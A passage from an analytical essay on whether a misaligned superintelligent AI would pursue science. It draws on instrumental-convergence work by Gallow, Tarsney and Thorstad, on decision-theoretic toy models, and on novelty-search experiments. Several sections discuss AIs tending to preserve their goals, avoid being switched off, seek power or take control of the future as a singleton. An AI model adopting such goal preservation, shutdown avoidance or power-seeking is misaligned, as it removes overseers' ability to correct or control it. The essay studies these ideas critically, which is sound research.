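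Designers could try to correct this by giving some information more weight than the rest. They would then have to decide what counts as interesting, and people disagree about that almost as much as they do about morality. Musk chose curiosity partly to avoid deciding whose morality an AI should have, but he would still have to decide whose interests should guide its curiosity. An AI that shared physicists' interests would lead to a different future from one that shared historians' interests. Alexander's point about training also applies, since the AI might learn interests that matched the intended ones only in the cases its trainers had tested.

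The agent would probably never stop inquiring, but its discoveries might become very small. Cohen and colleagues note that if its initial uncertainty is finite, it can gain only a finite amount of information. It would have no other goal to turn to when little was left to learn, so it would keep pursuing ever smaller gains, like the AI that rechecks its 32 paperclips, and could spend most of its existence filling in minor details about things like pebbles.

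## The case that no default can be predicted

How much science an AI would do seems to depend on its final goal, whether that is paperclips, pebbles or cheesecake. Some philosophers think that if we didn't know the goal, we could predict very little about what the AI would do, including whether it would do research. They grant the orthogonality thesis, at least for the sake of argument, and ask what follows if an AI could have any final goal.

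### An AI with random desires

The philosopher J. Dmitri Gallow, in *Instrumental Divergence* (2024), imagines a superintelligent AI called Sia whose desires nobody knows. He represents these desires with a function D, which gives each possible world W a higher number, D(W), the better W satisfies them. A world is a complete history, including everything Sia does.

Gallow treats Sia's desires as a random draw that meets three conditions:

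- We expect every world to satisfy Sia equally well on average.
- The value of any world is as likely to fall a certain distance above that average as the same distance below it.
- Learning how much Sia likes one world tells us nothing about how much it likes another.

He then looks for acts that Sia is more likely to choose than chance would suggest, which means a probability above 1/n when there are n options. An act can meet this low standard and still be unlikely.

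With only two possible acts, Sia is equally likely to prefer either one, even if the choice is between developing fusion power and dancing the Macarena. With three or more acts, some can be more likely than others, because the expected value of an unpredictable act is an average over many worlds, and averages are rarely extreme. Suppose two acts each lead to one known world, while the third, an experiment, leads to one of four worlds with equal probability. If Sia's desires follow a bell curve, it will choose the experiment about 28% of the time and each of the other acts about 36% of the time.

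Sia has a slight bias towards acts that leave less to chance. Gallow finds that it also tends to preserve its present desires and to make choices that allow it more choices later. He finds no bias towards the other items on Bostrom's list, which are survival, cognitive enhancement, technology and resources. If anything, he thinks the bias against chance counts slightly against research, because Sia can't easily predict what a new technology will lead to, or what it would choose once it was more intelligent.

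The bias towards preserving desires matters for science because it would make an AI more likely to keep its original attitude to knowledge, whether it loved knowledge or was indifferent to it. Suppose Sia can keep its desires and then pick either a or b, or it can adopt new desires that will make it pick a. Sia keeps its desires in two of these three possible futures, so if each is equally likely to be its favourite, it will keep them two times out of three.

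*A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence*, by Helena Ward and Jen Semler, disputes even this result by denying that rationality requires an agent to preserve its goals. It argues that an agent that drops a goal no longer has it, so the agent isn't failing to pursue a goal of its own.

### Whether more choices means more research

Sia's preference for having further choices seems to restore a reason to expect it to do science, since discoveries often make new things possible. A small decision tree shows how strong this effect is. Sia can build a familiar kind of factory now or do research that might lead to four new designs. Each design leads to a different world, and Sia's desires again follow a bell curve. The table gives the probability that Sia chooses research.

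| What the research leads to | Probability that Sia chooses it |
|---|---|
| All four designs, and Sia picks one | 80% |
| Two of the four, decided by a coin toss, and Sia picks one | about 69% |
| One of the four, decided by chance | 50% |

In the top row, four of the five possible worlds lie beyond the research, so Sia's favourite is probably one of those four. In the bottom row, Sia has no choices left once the research is over and would have to accept whatever it got, so the research is no more attractive than the old factory.

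Research is therefore more likely when its results are both useful and fairly predictable. But much scientific research isn't sure to produce such results, and Sia could often keep its options open without doing any. Gallow describes a game in which Sia can take today's prize and stop, or wait for tomorrow's. With a hundred different prizes, Sia will wait on the first day 99% of the time. A real AI with this bias might leave the Earth intact so that it could decide later what to do with it, without ever studying the life there.

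The bias can also favour recklessness. In another of Gallow's examples, Sia can choose a safe option that ends the game or play Russian roulette. If it survives, it faces the same choice again. Sia is much more likely to play than to stop, because playing might lead to more choices. By the same reasoning, it might favour a dangerous experiment that could make many others possible.

There is also a problem with counting choices at all, which the philosopher David Thorstad (2026) raises in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* against a 2021 theorem by the AI researcher Alexander Turner and colleagues. They proved that, for most ways of reassigning an AI's rewards among the available states, going where there are more options is at least as good as going where there are fewer. They concluded that AIs would tend to avoid being switched off, since that leaves only one option.

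Thorstad replaces the "off" state with a place he calls Dreamland. An AI that enters can never leave, but it can move freely among a huge number of states inside, each involving something harmless like counting sheep. If Dreamland is big enough, the theorem implies that most AIs would tend to go there. We could then make AIs safe just by telling them about it. If that seems absurd because the states are so alike, then the number of options isn't what matters, and we can't use it to predict that AIs will avoid being switched off.

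The same doubt applies to research. Learning to arrange a million pebbles in any order would give an AI far more options than learning to build a fusion reactor, but whether it would learn this depends on whether it cares how the pebbles are arranged.

### Objections to the model

When Gallow published a draft online, several readers objected to his third condition, that how much Sia likes one world is no evidence of how much it likes another. On Gallow's assumptions, Sia might love one history and hate another that differs only in an extra experiment Sia ran in its third year, whereas a paperclip maximizer would hardly care about the difference.

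The result depends on whether Sia cares about the research itself or only about which factory it ends up with. Suppose research lets Sia build either its old factory or one new kind. If Sia cares only about the factory, research can't make things worse. Half the time it will want the new factory, and otherwise it will be indifferent to the research. If it also has random feelings about the research, it must compare three unrelated worlds, and a third of the time it will like the one without research best.

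Gallow considers agents that care only about results, but he thinks we shouldn't assume a real AI would be one. For example, an AI that loves calculating pi might hate to take a break from it. That is fair, but it doesn't justify treating every pair of histories as unrelated. Most of the goals in this debate, such as making paperclips or cheesecake, make similar worlds similarly good.

Another critic pointed out that Gallow's result about pairs of acts is much weaker when the acts are long plans. Suppose Sia has 1,000 possible plans, each equally likely to be its favourite, and 990 of them begin with improving its technology. Sia will then almost certainly begin that way.

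The critic proposed a model with a million time steps and lasting technology. A much smaller version shows the idea. An AI starts at zero on a number line and has 1,000 moves, each of which shifts it by 0.01. It can spend its first move developing technology that makes every later move ten times as long. Without the technology it can travel at most 10 units, and with it nearly 100. The AI wants to finish as close as possible to a target, which is equally likely to be anywhere between −100 and 100. Developing the technology first is worthwhile for about 90% of possible targets, because it lets the AI get further without any extra moves.

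Gallow replied to the original version that there would be two opposing biases. More plans would begin with technology, but those plans might also leave more to chance, and he had no idea which bias would be stronger. The critic answered that in a fully predictable world where technology doesn't change the number of available actions, neither bias would apply and technology would still help. This seems right, as long as most of the AI's possible targets are far away. If all of them were within 10 units of its starting point, the AI could reach them without any technology.

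Some readers rejected the idea of a random goal. There are many ways to spread probabilities over possible goals, and they thought the only non-arbitrary distribution was the one our training methods produce. Gallow replied that believers in instrumental convergence make claims about which actions would serve "most" goals, so they need to explain what they mean by "most".

### Random agents and power

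Christian Tarsney's *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (2025) gives such an account, which is more favourable to instrumental convergence than Gallow's. Tarsney's "random agent" maximises expected utility, with utilities assigned to final outcomes. He assumes that it is no more likely to favour one outcome than another, that no pattern of preferences is ruled out, and that it isn't indifferent to everything. Unlike Gallow, he doesn't assume that its attitudes to different outcomes are unrelated.

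Tarsney calls a means weakly convergent if a random agent is at least as likely to choose it as to pass it up, strictly convergent if the agent is more likely to choose it, and absolutely convergent if the agent is practically certain to choose it. He understands power as the range of probabilities an agent can give to the possible outcomes. If one situation allows everything another does and more, moving into the first is strictly convergent. If the move expands what the agent can do in every direction, it is absolutely convergent.

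Information can increase power in this sense. Suppose an AI can drill at one of two sites, only one of which contains ore. Without a survey, it has a 50% chance of finding ore wherever it drills. With a free survey, it can ensure that it finds ore, ensure that it doesn't, or choose any probability in between. An AI that wants the ore gains from the survey, and so does one that wants the ore to stay in the ground. Neither can lose by having the survey, because it could still ignore the results and drill at random.

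Free information is therefore at least weakly convergent, for the same reason that the value of information is never negative in the standard formula. This gives some reason to expect an AI with unknown goals to do science, but Tarsney stresses that information is almost never free.

We also can't always say which of two situations gives an agent more power. For example, an AI facing ten possible futures might have a choice between two kinds of research. Defensive research would let it rule out any one future and leave the other nine equally likely. Engineering research would let it make any one future three times as likely as each of the others. The table, which adapts an example from Tarsney's proof, shows the probability that the AI ends up with a future it likes.

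| | Defensive research | Engineering research |
|---|---|---|
| An AI that likes every future but one | 100% | 92% |
| An AI that likes only one future | 11% | 25% |

An AI that would accept every outcome but one should study how to prevent that outcome, while an AI that would accept only one should study how to bring it about. Tarsney proves that no complete ranking of situations by power could predict the choices of every kind of random agent. So even if we knew that an AI would do research, we might not be able to predict which research.

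Tarsney thinks instrumental convergence predicts more when an AI has a good chance of gaining absolute or near-absolute power, meaning the ability to bring about any outcome with certainty or near-certainty. Whatever an agent wants, it can't do better than that, so most agents would find such power tempting unless they were already doing very well or had to give up a lot to get it. He thinks the theory predicts relatively little in a world of many competing agents, where none could hope for that much power and trying to get it would be risky.

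A misaligned AI that has taken control of the future would have absolute power only over its rivals. It still couldn't reach a distant galaxy if it didn't know how to build the probe. If most of the outcomes that matter to it are beyond its present technology, then by Tarsney's reasoning it would have a strong motive for research, but this motive would weaken as it approached technological maturity. If it already knew how to get the outcome it wanted, being able to bring about others would add nothing.

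Tarsney also considers agents that intrinsically dislike seeking power. He suggests that if we know nothing about an AI's preferences, this dislike is no more likely than a liking, so agents might still lean towards power on balance. The same reasoning applies to a dislike of experiments. It would make any single AI harder to predict, but across many possible AIs it should roughly cancel out against curiosity, leaving the practical benefits of research as a reason to do it.

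### How far an AI would go

An AI may not pursue something even if it would help. Gallow notes that a billion dollars would help him achieve his ends, but he won't try to become a billionaire, because he doesn't value the money more than the time it would take. Thorstad (2024), in *What power-seeking theorems do not show*, separates three claims that are easy to confuse, and each has a counterpart for science. The right-hand column extends his argument to science, which he doesn't discuss as a goal.

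| Thorstad's claim | In general | Applied to science |
|---|---|---|
| Goal Realization | Some means would help agents with many different goals | Broad knowledge would be useful to most AIs |
| Goal Pursuit | Many intelligent agents would probably pursue those means | Most AIs would do some research |
| Catastrophic Goal Pursuit | They would pursue them far enough to disempower humanity permanently | Most AIs would put research ahead of nearly everything else |

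Thorstad argues that people often establish something like the claim in the first row, then assume the one in the last row without arguing for it. He finds money useful and hopes his employer will keep paying him, but he wouldn't rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people and the law. Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne make a similar point about countries, which can seek power without wiping out all their competitors.

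Thorstad quotes a hypothetical example of an extreme pursuit of knowledge from the computer scientist Stuart Russell, in which an AI that wants to cure cancer as fast as possible gives tumours to every living person so that it can test millions of compounds. When Thorstad put the idea to GPT-4o, an OpenAI language model, it replied that it wouldn't do this and gave sensible moral reasons. This is decent evidence that AIs can understand an instruction without taking it absurdly literally, but much weaker evidence about what a misaligned AI would want.

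The difference between pursuing something to some extent and pursuing it to an extreme may matter less for whether an AI would do science than for Thorstad's question about human survival. The cheesecake eater did a million years of research with a billionth of its galaxies, which is far from extreme. Gallow would warn us not to assume that other AIs would consider this a small sacrifice. A sacrifice is something an agent doesn't want, so calling research a small sacrifice for a superintelligence already assumes something about its desires.

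Thorstad also objects that we learn little about an AI's actual goals by counting possible ones. He uses the example that he would rather help an old lady across the street than rob her. Someone could swap the values he gives those two outcomes to describe a man who prefers robbery, and could add blackmail and murder to describe many more such men. That doesn't make it likely that Thorstad could have turned out that way. Similarly, an AI's designers choose its training for a purpose, so its attitude to science needn't resemble a random draw.

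As Tarsney points out, Gallow and Thorstad have mostly shown that certain arguments for convergence fail. Neither claims to have proved that AIs with different goals would behave differently. So even if their criticisms succeed, we can't conclude that a misaligned AI would neglect science, only that we would need to know more about its goals to predict whether it would.

### Sorting goals by the knowledge they need

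We would often need to know surprisingly precise details of an AI's goal to predict what knowledge it would pursue. Gallow gives the example of an AI whose only goal is to bring you a quart of milk from the shop as soon as possible. It has no use for advanced technology or a better mind, since acquiring them would delay the milk. The table compares it with three other AIs whose goals also involve milk. Apart from Gallow's example, the entries are inferences from the arguments above.

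| What the AI wants | What it has reason to learn | What it has reason not to learn |
|---|---|---|
| As much milk as possible, anywhere in the universe | Physics, engineering, computing and a lot of chemistry | Only what isn't worth the resources |
| To bring you one quart as soon as possible | The way to the shop | Anything that would delay the milk |
| To be as certain as possible that the milk arrived | Whatever bears on that one delivery | Very little, if it has nothing else to do |
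| Never to find out whether the milk arrived | How to avoid the news | Whether the milk arrived |

The case for broad science applies well to the AI in the first row and hardly at all to the AI in the second. The AI in the third row resembles Bostrom's AI that keeps checking its 32 paperclips.

The last row is less odd than it looks, because many people don't want to know how a film ends. Gallow allows that Sia might likewise prefer not to know what the future holds. An AI that enjoyed guessing could have a similar reason to leave some questions unanswered.

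Knowledge can also harm an AI whose goal would normally benefit from it. In one of Gallow's puzzles, Sia wants only paperclips and will soon have the chance to give one away. A perfect predictor has already awarded Sia 100 paperclips if it predicted that Sia would give the one away, and nothing otherwise. Sia will learn the prediction unless it first gives up 90 paperclips to stay ignorant.

Suppose Sia always picks whichever act it would be happiest to learn it had picked. If it knows the prediction, the award is settled and giving away a paperclip would only leave it with one fewer, so it will refuse. The predictor will have foreseen this, and Sia will get nothing. If it doesn't know the prediction, giving away the paperclip is good news, because it means that the 100 are already there. Sia will then end up with 100 − 90 − 1 = 9 paperclips, so it does better by remaining ignorant. It could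 get 99 by binding itself in advance to give the paperclip away whatever it learned. A singleton would rarely meet anyone able to predict it this well, so cases like this probably wouldn't prevent it from doing much of its science.

We can't predict how much science a misaligned AI would pursue by counting the possible goals of each kind, because we can describe as many as we like of every kind. It would help more to know whether the AI's goals involve large amounts of something and whether they have a deadline. Goals that involve large amounts tend to require a lot of science, while urgent tasks tend to require very little.

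An AI with an aversion to knowledge wouldn't necessarily be ignorant, either. One that wanted nobody ever to discover how a certain beetle finds its way would avoid the subject itself and might destroy the beetles. But aliens might work out the answer from similar insects of their own, so the AI could end up building telescopes and probes to look for them.

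## Whether useful knowledge runs out

The cheesecake eater stops experimenting once further improvements are too small to matter. This assumes there is a limit to what is worth learning about cheesecake. Whether an AI stops doing research for its goal therefore depends partly on what the AI wants and partly on whether useful discoveries run out.

### A game that rewards endless exploration

*Exploration Unbound* (Arumugam, Xu and Van Roy, 2024) describes a student who wants to learn the digits of pi from an unscrupulous teacher. Each day the student recites as many digits as he likes. If they are all correct, the teacher pays him, and pays more for a longer answer. If any digit is wrong, the student pays the teacher, and again pays more for a longer answer. He can safely repeat the digits he knows or risk guessing the next one.

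Suppose there is a maximum payment, and the student values money less the later it arrives. If repeating the digits he knows is the best choice today, it will also be the best choice tomorrow, because repeating them teaches him nothing and so he faces the same decision. He can therefore settle on one answer permanently. Without a maximum payment, whenever he settled, he might have done better by learning more first.

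The formal version of the game uses a hidden sequence of whole numbers. Reciting the first k numbers correctly earns αᵏ points, and finding the next number takes τ guesses on average. Suppose α is 2 and τ is 4. An agent that knows three terms can earn 8 points a turn by repeating them. If it guesses a fourth, it has a one-in-four chance of being right and earning 16, and otherwise it loses 8. On average, a guess therefore earns

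¼ × 16 − ¾ × 8 = −2

which is 10 points worse than playing safe. But a correct guess lets the agent earn 8 extra points on every later turn. With n turns still to come, the expected gain is 2n, so the guess is worth making if n is more than 5.

| Terms known | Points for playing safe | Average points from a guess | Extra points per later turn if the guess is right | Later turns needed to justify a guess |
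|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 8 | −2 | 8 | More than 5 |
| 10 | 1,024 | −256 | 1,024 | More than 5 |
| 20 | 1,048,576 | −262,144 | 1,048,576 | More than 5 |

The last column never changes, because the possible gains grow as fast as the possible losses. In the earlier lever game, where no lever could pay more than one coin, a player who had found a lever paying 0.9 coins needed more than 80 later pulls to justify trying another, and a player who had found one paying 0.99 coins needed more than 9,800.

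Arumugam and colleagues prove that an agent that stops exploring is never optimal in their game. If it settles for 8 points a turn, an agent that keeps exploring and finds a fourth term will earn 16 a turn and eventually overtake it. The proof still holds if the agent values later points less, provided the discount isn't too steep. With these numbers, the agent must value each turn more than eight-ninths as much as the one before.

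An agent that always explores isn't optimal either. On average it makes three wrong guesses before finding the fourth term, losing 24 points, and the correct guess earns only 16. If it immediately starts guessing the fifth term, it never collects the reward for what it has learned.

Arumugam and colleagues conjecture that in a very long game with these numbers, the best agent would explore half the time. They sketch a proof but don't complete it. They also state as a theorem that, for a game of any fixed length, some constant mixture of exploring and playing safe is at least as good as any other plan. This can't be right for an agent that can count the turns, because exploring on the last turn can't improve a later one. In a game of 20 turns, an agent that tossed a coin to decide whether to explore would average about 29 points. One that explored for 15 turns and played safe for the last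 five would average about 115.

So an agent that knows when the game will end should still do its research first and then use the results. The proof that an agent should never stop researching requires both an endless game and unlimited rewards.

### Whether the universe could be like the game

A paperclip maximizer's rewards do have a limit if it can reach only a finite amount of matter. In *This is the Dream Time*, the economist Robin Hanson puts the number of atoms in our galaxy at 10⁷⁰. A one-gram steel paperclip contains about 10²² atoms, so the galaxy could supply at most about 10⁴⁸ paperclips. An AI that started with one paperclip and doubled its output with every discovery would reach this limit after 160 discoveries. The 20 billion galaxies that Ord counts as reachable would allow only about 34 more. If each discovery took four attempts, as in the game, the AI would need fewer than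 800 attempts in total.

Real discoveries would usually help much less than that. But even if each one raised output by just 1%, the AI could make only about 13,500 of them before it ran out of atoms.

Arumugam and colleagues suggest that some real tasks might have no limit. However good a chatbot's answer is, for example, there might always be a better one. But there are only finitely many possible answers of any given length, so one of them must be the best, or tie for best. Endless improvement would require longer and longer answers, and eventually the computer would have no room to store them.

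The same reasoning applies to any goal that concerns the state of a finite region, if that region can be in only finitely many states. In a 2009 comment quoted in *This can't go on*, Ord pointed out that the finite number of states is a conjecture, though most people who know about it think it is probably true. He added that a limit can exist without anyone knowing how high it is. *Staving off cosmic Malthus* (2009) suggests that there may be room for more information, or more minds, than Hanson's count of atoms implies. The extra room matters little for paperclips, which need atoms, but an AI that wanted to run as many simulations as possible might have far more to discover.

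An AI could also keep searching for the best design without ever finding it, but it would eventually have too little to gain from continuing. A device with 300 switches, each either on or off, has about 2 × 10⁹⁰ possible settings, more than there are atoms in the galaxy, so the AI couldn't test them all. But if its current design already achieved 90% of what was possible, at most ten further discoveries could each add a percentage point, and at most a thousand could each add a hundredth of a point.

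The limits depend on present physics, which might be wrong. Suppose an AI thinks there is a one-in-a-billion chance that some undiscovered physics would let it double its output another 40 times, making about a trillion times as many paperclips. If it values every paperclip equally, this chance is worth about a thousand times everything it could otherwise make. Each failed experiment should lower its estimate, but even a chance of one in 10²¹ would be worth about a billionth of everything it could otherwise make. A paperclip maximizer might therefore go on testing fundamental physics long after it had learned all the metallurgy it needed.

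### Technological maturity

Bostrom (2009), in *The Future of Humanity*, discusses whether technological development could ever be complete. He uses "technology" to mean all the useful information a culture can pass on, so language and double-entry bookkeeping count as well as tractors. In this sense, an AI that had reached technological maturity would have very little useful knowledge left to find.

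According to his technological completion conjecture, scientific and technological work will eventually produce every important basic capability that some possible technology could provide, unless that work effectively ceases. The order of research wouldn't matter in the long run. A civilisation that neglected some capability might still reach it indirectly, or general progress might make it so easy to reach directly that a tiny effort would be enough.

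Bostrom describes two ways the conjecture could be false. One is that some technology might be physically possible but too difficult for anyone ever to develop. For example, a machine might be so complex and so intolerant of errors that nobody could build it by trial and error or test its parts separately. He thinks such barriers are unlikely to block every route to a radically more advanced civilisation.

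The other possibility is that research continues but some technologies are never developed. This seems quite likely under a misaligned AI. A paperclip maximizer might know enough biology to cure a human disease with an afternoon's work but have no reason to do it. It would consider its technology complete when it had everything useful for making paperclips, though people might think it had left a great deal undone.

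The conjecture gives only limited support to the idea that inquiry would end. It concerns what research would achieve if it continued, and it covers only important basic capabilities. Being able to reach another galaxy is one of these, but knowing the best hull thickness for every speed probably isn't. An AI could have all the basic capabilities and still have many details to improve.

Physical limits are stronger evidence that such improvements would become unimportant. Fusing hydrogen into helium releases about 0.7% of its mass as energy. An AI that could convert all of the mass to energy would get about 140 times as much, or just over seven doublings. After that, no discovery could get more energy from the same hydrogen unless our physics is wrong.

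The AI might not recognise that it had reached maturity, though. Suppose a million research projects in a row have found nothing useful. If the AI began by treating every possible success rate as equally likely, it should now give the next project about a one-in-a-million chance of success. A project that used a billionth of its resources would still be worthwhile if success would raise output by more than 0.1%. The AI could reasonably keep looking long after its last useful discovery.

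### Hanson's brief age of discovery

Hanson thinks that we live in an unusual and brief period of rapid discovery. He expects our distant descendants to know nearly everything worth knowing, so that important new discoveries will be rare. In *Dreamtime drift*, written almost 15 years later, he still contrasted our time with a future of much slower growth and innovation.

His reasoning is partly arithmetic. If income doubled only once a century for a million years, it would grow by a factor of about 10³⁰⁰⁰, which he thinks is impossible with the atoms of one galaxy. Center on Long-Term Risk's *The future of growth* quotes another of his calculations, in which the economy keeps doubling every 15 years or so and grows by a factor of 10²⁰⁰ in ten thousand years. Even with one doubling a century, growth would pass a factor of 10⁷⁰ in about 23,000 years, less than a fortieth of the time the cheesecake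 eater's research lasts.

This is strong evidence that growth can't continue at such rates, unless value can increase enormously without using more matter. It is weaker evidence that discovery must end, because many discoveries, such as new species of beetle, don't make anyone richer. Similarly, Murphy argues in *Limits to economic growth* that physical limits may soon end economic expansion, but an economy that had stopped growing could still employ scientists.

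A paperclip maximizer wouldn't put resources into such work, so Hanson's arithmetic applies more directly to it than to a curious AI. If output can't keep doubling, research can't keep producing the gains that would justify doing it on a large scale.

### Mathematics and goals that never finish

Mathematics is the clearest case of knowledge that never runs out, because an AI would always have another digit of pi to compute and another theorem to prove. Kurt Gödel also proved that any consistent set of axioms that covers ordinary arithmetic, and that a computer could list, leaves some questions about whole numbers unsettled.

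Most of these truths would be useless to most AIs. Geometry can supply a new problem for every number, such as finding the smallest box that can hold 1,000 paperclips, then 1,001, and so on. But an AI that always packed its paperclips in thousands would need only the answer for 1,000. An AI would keep doing research because mathematics is endless only if its goal kept making new mathematics valuable.

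This is easy to arrange for some goals, because the AI values the calculations or proofs themselves. The table lists four mathematical goals, assuming the AI has unlimited time and memory. Bostrom's pi calculator and Minsky's AI with the Riemann hypothesis appeared earlier, and the other two are new examples.

| What the AI wants | Whether its work ends | Whether it keeps needing new ideas |
|---|---|---|
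| To calculate digits of pi | Never | No, because one program can produce every digit |
| To prove or disprove the Riemann hypothesis | When it succeeds, which might be never | Until it succeeds |
| To prove as many theorems as possible | Never | No, because it can prove 1 + 1 = 2, then 2 + 1 = 3, and continue |
| To settle the shortest open question about whole numbers, then the next shortest | Never | Yes, because no single method can settle them all |

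Only the AI in the last row has a goal that plainly demands open-ended discovery, and those discoveries are all about whole numbers. Like the pi calculator, it might learn all the physics and engineering it needs and still continue with arithmetic.

In a finite universe, an AI would also eventually run out of memory. Bostrom notes that a closed system with finitely many possible states must either settle into one state forever or return to earlier states. Once an AI had gathered all the matter it could reach, it could add to its memory only by compressing or deleting something. It would eventually have to stop learning or start relearning things it had forgotten.

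This limit is still much further away than a paperclip maximizer's. With one digit stored per atom, the galaxies within reach would hold about 2 × 10⁸⁰ digits of pi, all equally valuable to the AI. The paperclip maximizer could make at most about 13,500 discoveries that each raised its output by 1%. An AI with a mathematical goal could therefore keep finding things out for far longer, though most digits of pi would not ordinarily be called discoveries.

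### Rivals

Competition can make new knowledge valuable even when old knowledge would otherwise be good enough. In a shorter essay also called *The Future of Humanity*, Bostrom points out that when one country adopted policies that stopped its growth, others kept developing until they could invade it or force it to reform.

Suppose an AI that has done x units of research fights a rival that has done y units, and its chance of winning is

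x/(x + y)

If two rivals have each done 100 units of research, each has a 50% chance of winning. If one doubles its research, its chance rises to 67%, and if the other then doubles too, both are back at 50%. Neither is safer than before, but if one stopped while the other continued, its chance would fall.

A singleton has no rivals, so y is zero and its chance of winning is 100% however much research it has done. This fits Bostrom's point that a singleton has no arms-race reason to develop technology.

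Even an arms race might not keep science going forever. Once both rivals had the best weapons physics allows, neither could get ahead by inventing a better one. The descendants Hanson describes also live in a divided world, many of them close to subsistence, so they would have good reason to look for an advantage, yet he expects them to make few important discoveries.

Rival AIs could still learn about each other. If one worked out the other's battle plan, the other could change it, leaving something new to find out. This might continue for as long as both survived, but it would be closer to espionage than to open-ended science.

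### Aliens and simulators

A singleton can't be certain that it has no rivals anywhere. Bostrom warns that an AI unsure whether other superintelligences exist would face strategic considerations that we don't yet fully understand. For instance, if aliens had already taken the resources it could otherwise reach, it might be unable to expand.

A small chance of meeting aliens could justify a lot of preparation. Suppose an AI thinks there is a 1% chance that aliens will contest the galaxies it can reach, and that some research would raise the share it expects to keep in that case from 50% to 51%. On average, the research would save one ten-thousandth of those galaxies, or about two million. The AI would have good reason to study weapons, defences and astronomy early.

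This motive would probably weaken over time. The AI could finish its weapons research once it reached the limits of physics, though it might keep watching the sky. The expansion of the universe would also protect the AI, because galaxies beyond the event horizon, which its probes can no longer reach, can't send probes to it either.

Simulators are harder to rule out, since an AI could be inside a simulation no matter how far it had explored. Bostrom argues that at least one of three things is true: nearly all civilisations like ours die out before they can run detailed simulations of people like us, almost none of those that survive want to, or we are almost certainly living in a simulation.

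An AI that wanted to know whether it was in a simulation would have to estimate how often intelligent life arises, how long civilisations last and what they tend to want. So it might study biology, history and anthropology, most of which a paperclip maximizer would otherwise ignore. It might even dissect beetles to check that they were as detailed as physics predicts, since a simulator might have simplified them to save computing power.

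How long this would keep the AI busy depends on whether it could learn anything by looking. A careless simulator might leave evidence, but one that controlled everything the AI observed could make every beetle look perfect. The AI would learn nothing from a test that gave the same result in a real world and a simulated one. It might then remain uncertain forever about whether its paperclips were real, with no experiment worth doing to find out.

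## Whether useful discoveries can be found by looking only for what is useful

An AI that does research only to serve its goal has to choose projects before it knows what they will reveal. Many scientists think that people who choose projects for their usefulness miss the most useful discoveries, because those usually come from research with no practical aim. If this is also true of AIs, a paperclip maximizer would do badly unless it studied much more than what seemed relevant to making paperclips.

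### Flexner's argument for useless knowledge

In *The Usefulness of Useless Knowledge* (1939), the educator Abraham Flexner recalled asking George Eastman, the founder of Kodak, who had been the most useful worker in science. Eastman named Guglielmo Marconi, the radio pioneer. Flexner replied that Marconi had added only "the last technical detail". He credited James Clerk Maxwell, whose calculations of 1865 supplied the theory, and Heinrich Hertz, who detected electromagnetic waves in the late 1880s, and said that neither man had cared whether his work was useful.

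Flexner thought most of the great discoveries that eventually benefited people came from researchers who only wanted to satisfy their curiosity. Michael Faraday's experiments led to the electrical industry. Group theory, an abstract branch of mathematics, became the basis of the quantum theory of spectroscopy. As a student, Paul Ehrlich neglected his dissections and covered his desk with spots of coloured dye, and hospitals later used his stains to examine blood.

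An AI could accept all this and still not need curiosity, as long as it studied the same subjects for a different reason. But Flexner also made the stronger claim that the benefits of bacteriology could never have come about if the discoverers had been preoccupied with usefulness. If that were true of every kind of mind, an AI that was always thinking about paperclips would be a poor scientist.

Some of Flexner's own examples count against the stronger claim, because in them people working on practical problems produced results that nobody foresaw. Mathematicians developed probability theory to make sense of gambling. He says they failed at that, but insurance now depends on their work. Louis Pasteur drew far-reaching theoretical conclusions from the practical problems of brewers and grape growers. When the water supply to a spinning machine in a French rayon factory stopped by accident,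 the workmen found that the machine ran much better without it.

Flexner also listed successes without saying how many projects had failed. Suppose 90 of the 100 most useful discoveries came from projects driven by curiosity and 10 from practical projects. If there were 90,000 projects of the first kind and only 1,000 of the second, a practical project was ten times as likely to produce one of those discoveries. Flexner admitted that the waste "looks prodigious", but he thought the benefits of bacteriology alone far outweighed everything spent on developing it. An AI that agreed with him could tolerate similar waste to get those benefits.

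### Stepping stones in a maze

Curiosity might also help because the steps toward a discovery often seem to lead away from it. Lehman and Stanley (2011), in *Abandoning Objectives*, give the example of a Chinese finger trap, a woven tube that tightens when you try to pull your fingers out. To escape, you have to push them further in. They call a problem deceptive when rewarding apparent progress steers the search away from the solution, because the steps that lead there look like failures.

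They tested this idea with simulated robots in a maze. Each robot had six sensors that measured the distance to the nearest obstacles and four that showed the rough direction of the goal. A small artificial neural network controlled its movements. A program called NEAT evolved these networks by copying the ones with the best scores, with random changes, and testing the results. The experiment compared three ways of scoring a robot:

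- **Goal-seeking.** The closer the robot finished to the goal in a straight line, the higher its score.
- **Novelty search.** The further the robot finished from the places where earlier robots had finished, the higher its score. The goal had no effect on the score.
- **Random selection.** The score had nothing to do with what the robot did.

Everything else was the same. Each run could test up to 250,000 robots and succeeded if one finished within five units of the goal. The medium maze had some misleading dead ends. In the hard maze, a robot had to move far away from the goal before it could get there. The table gives the number of successful runs.

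| Maze | Novelty search | Goal-seeking | Random selection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medium | 40 of 40 | 40 of 40 | 21 of 40 |
| Hard | 39 of 40 | 3 of 40 | 4 of 40 |
| Hard, with two outer walls removed | 5 of 100 | 2 of 100 | Not tested |

Even in the medium maze, goal-seeking took an average of 56,334 tests, about three times the 18,274 that novelty search took. In the hard maze, the goal-seeking robots kept getting stuck in dead ends near the goal, and rewarding them for getting close worked no better than choosing at random.

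Stanley describes a similar problem with images that people bred on a computer by repeatedly choosing the ones they found interesting. One line of images led to a skull. A program that instead rewarded images for resembling the skull typically produced terrible results, even after 30,000 generations, because the images that led to the skull hadn't looked like skulls.

The goal-seeking in the maze was much cruder than a superintelligence's would be. The scoring rule measured progress by straight-line distance to the goal, whereas a driver with a map will head away from her destination to reach a motorway. A planner that understood the maze would also move away from the goal when necessary, without valuing novelty. But nobody has a map of undiscovered science. An AI would have to guess which results would lead to useful discoveries, and the experiment shows that a plausible guess can hinder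 the search.

Novelty search also usually failed when Lehman and Stanley opened the maze so that robots could leave it. It succeeded in five of 100 runs, which was not significantly better than goal-seeking's two. Once outside, a robot could finish somewhere new by wandering off in a slightly different direction, without learning anything about walls. Science is open in much the same way, because an AI could always find something new by inspecting another million pebbles. An AI that looked for novelty would therefore still need some idea of which kinds tend to lead to useful discoveries.

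In the original maze experiment, the search method ignored the goal, but the experimenters used the goal to decide which robots counted as different. They wanted a robot to reach a certain place, so they counted robots as different only if they finished in different places, whatever route they took. They also checked every robot against the goal so they would know when to stop the search. A paperclip maximizer could likewise run a search that ignored paperclips, watch the results for anything it could use, and stop when the search no longer helped.

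### Two histories of invention

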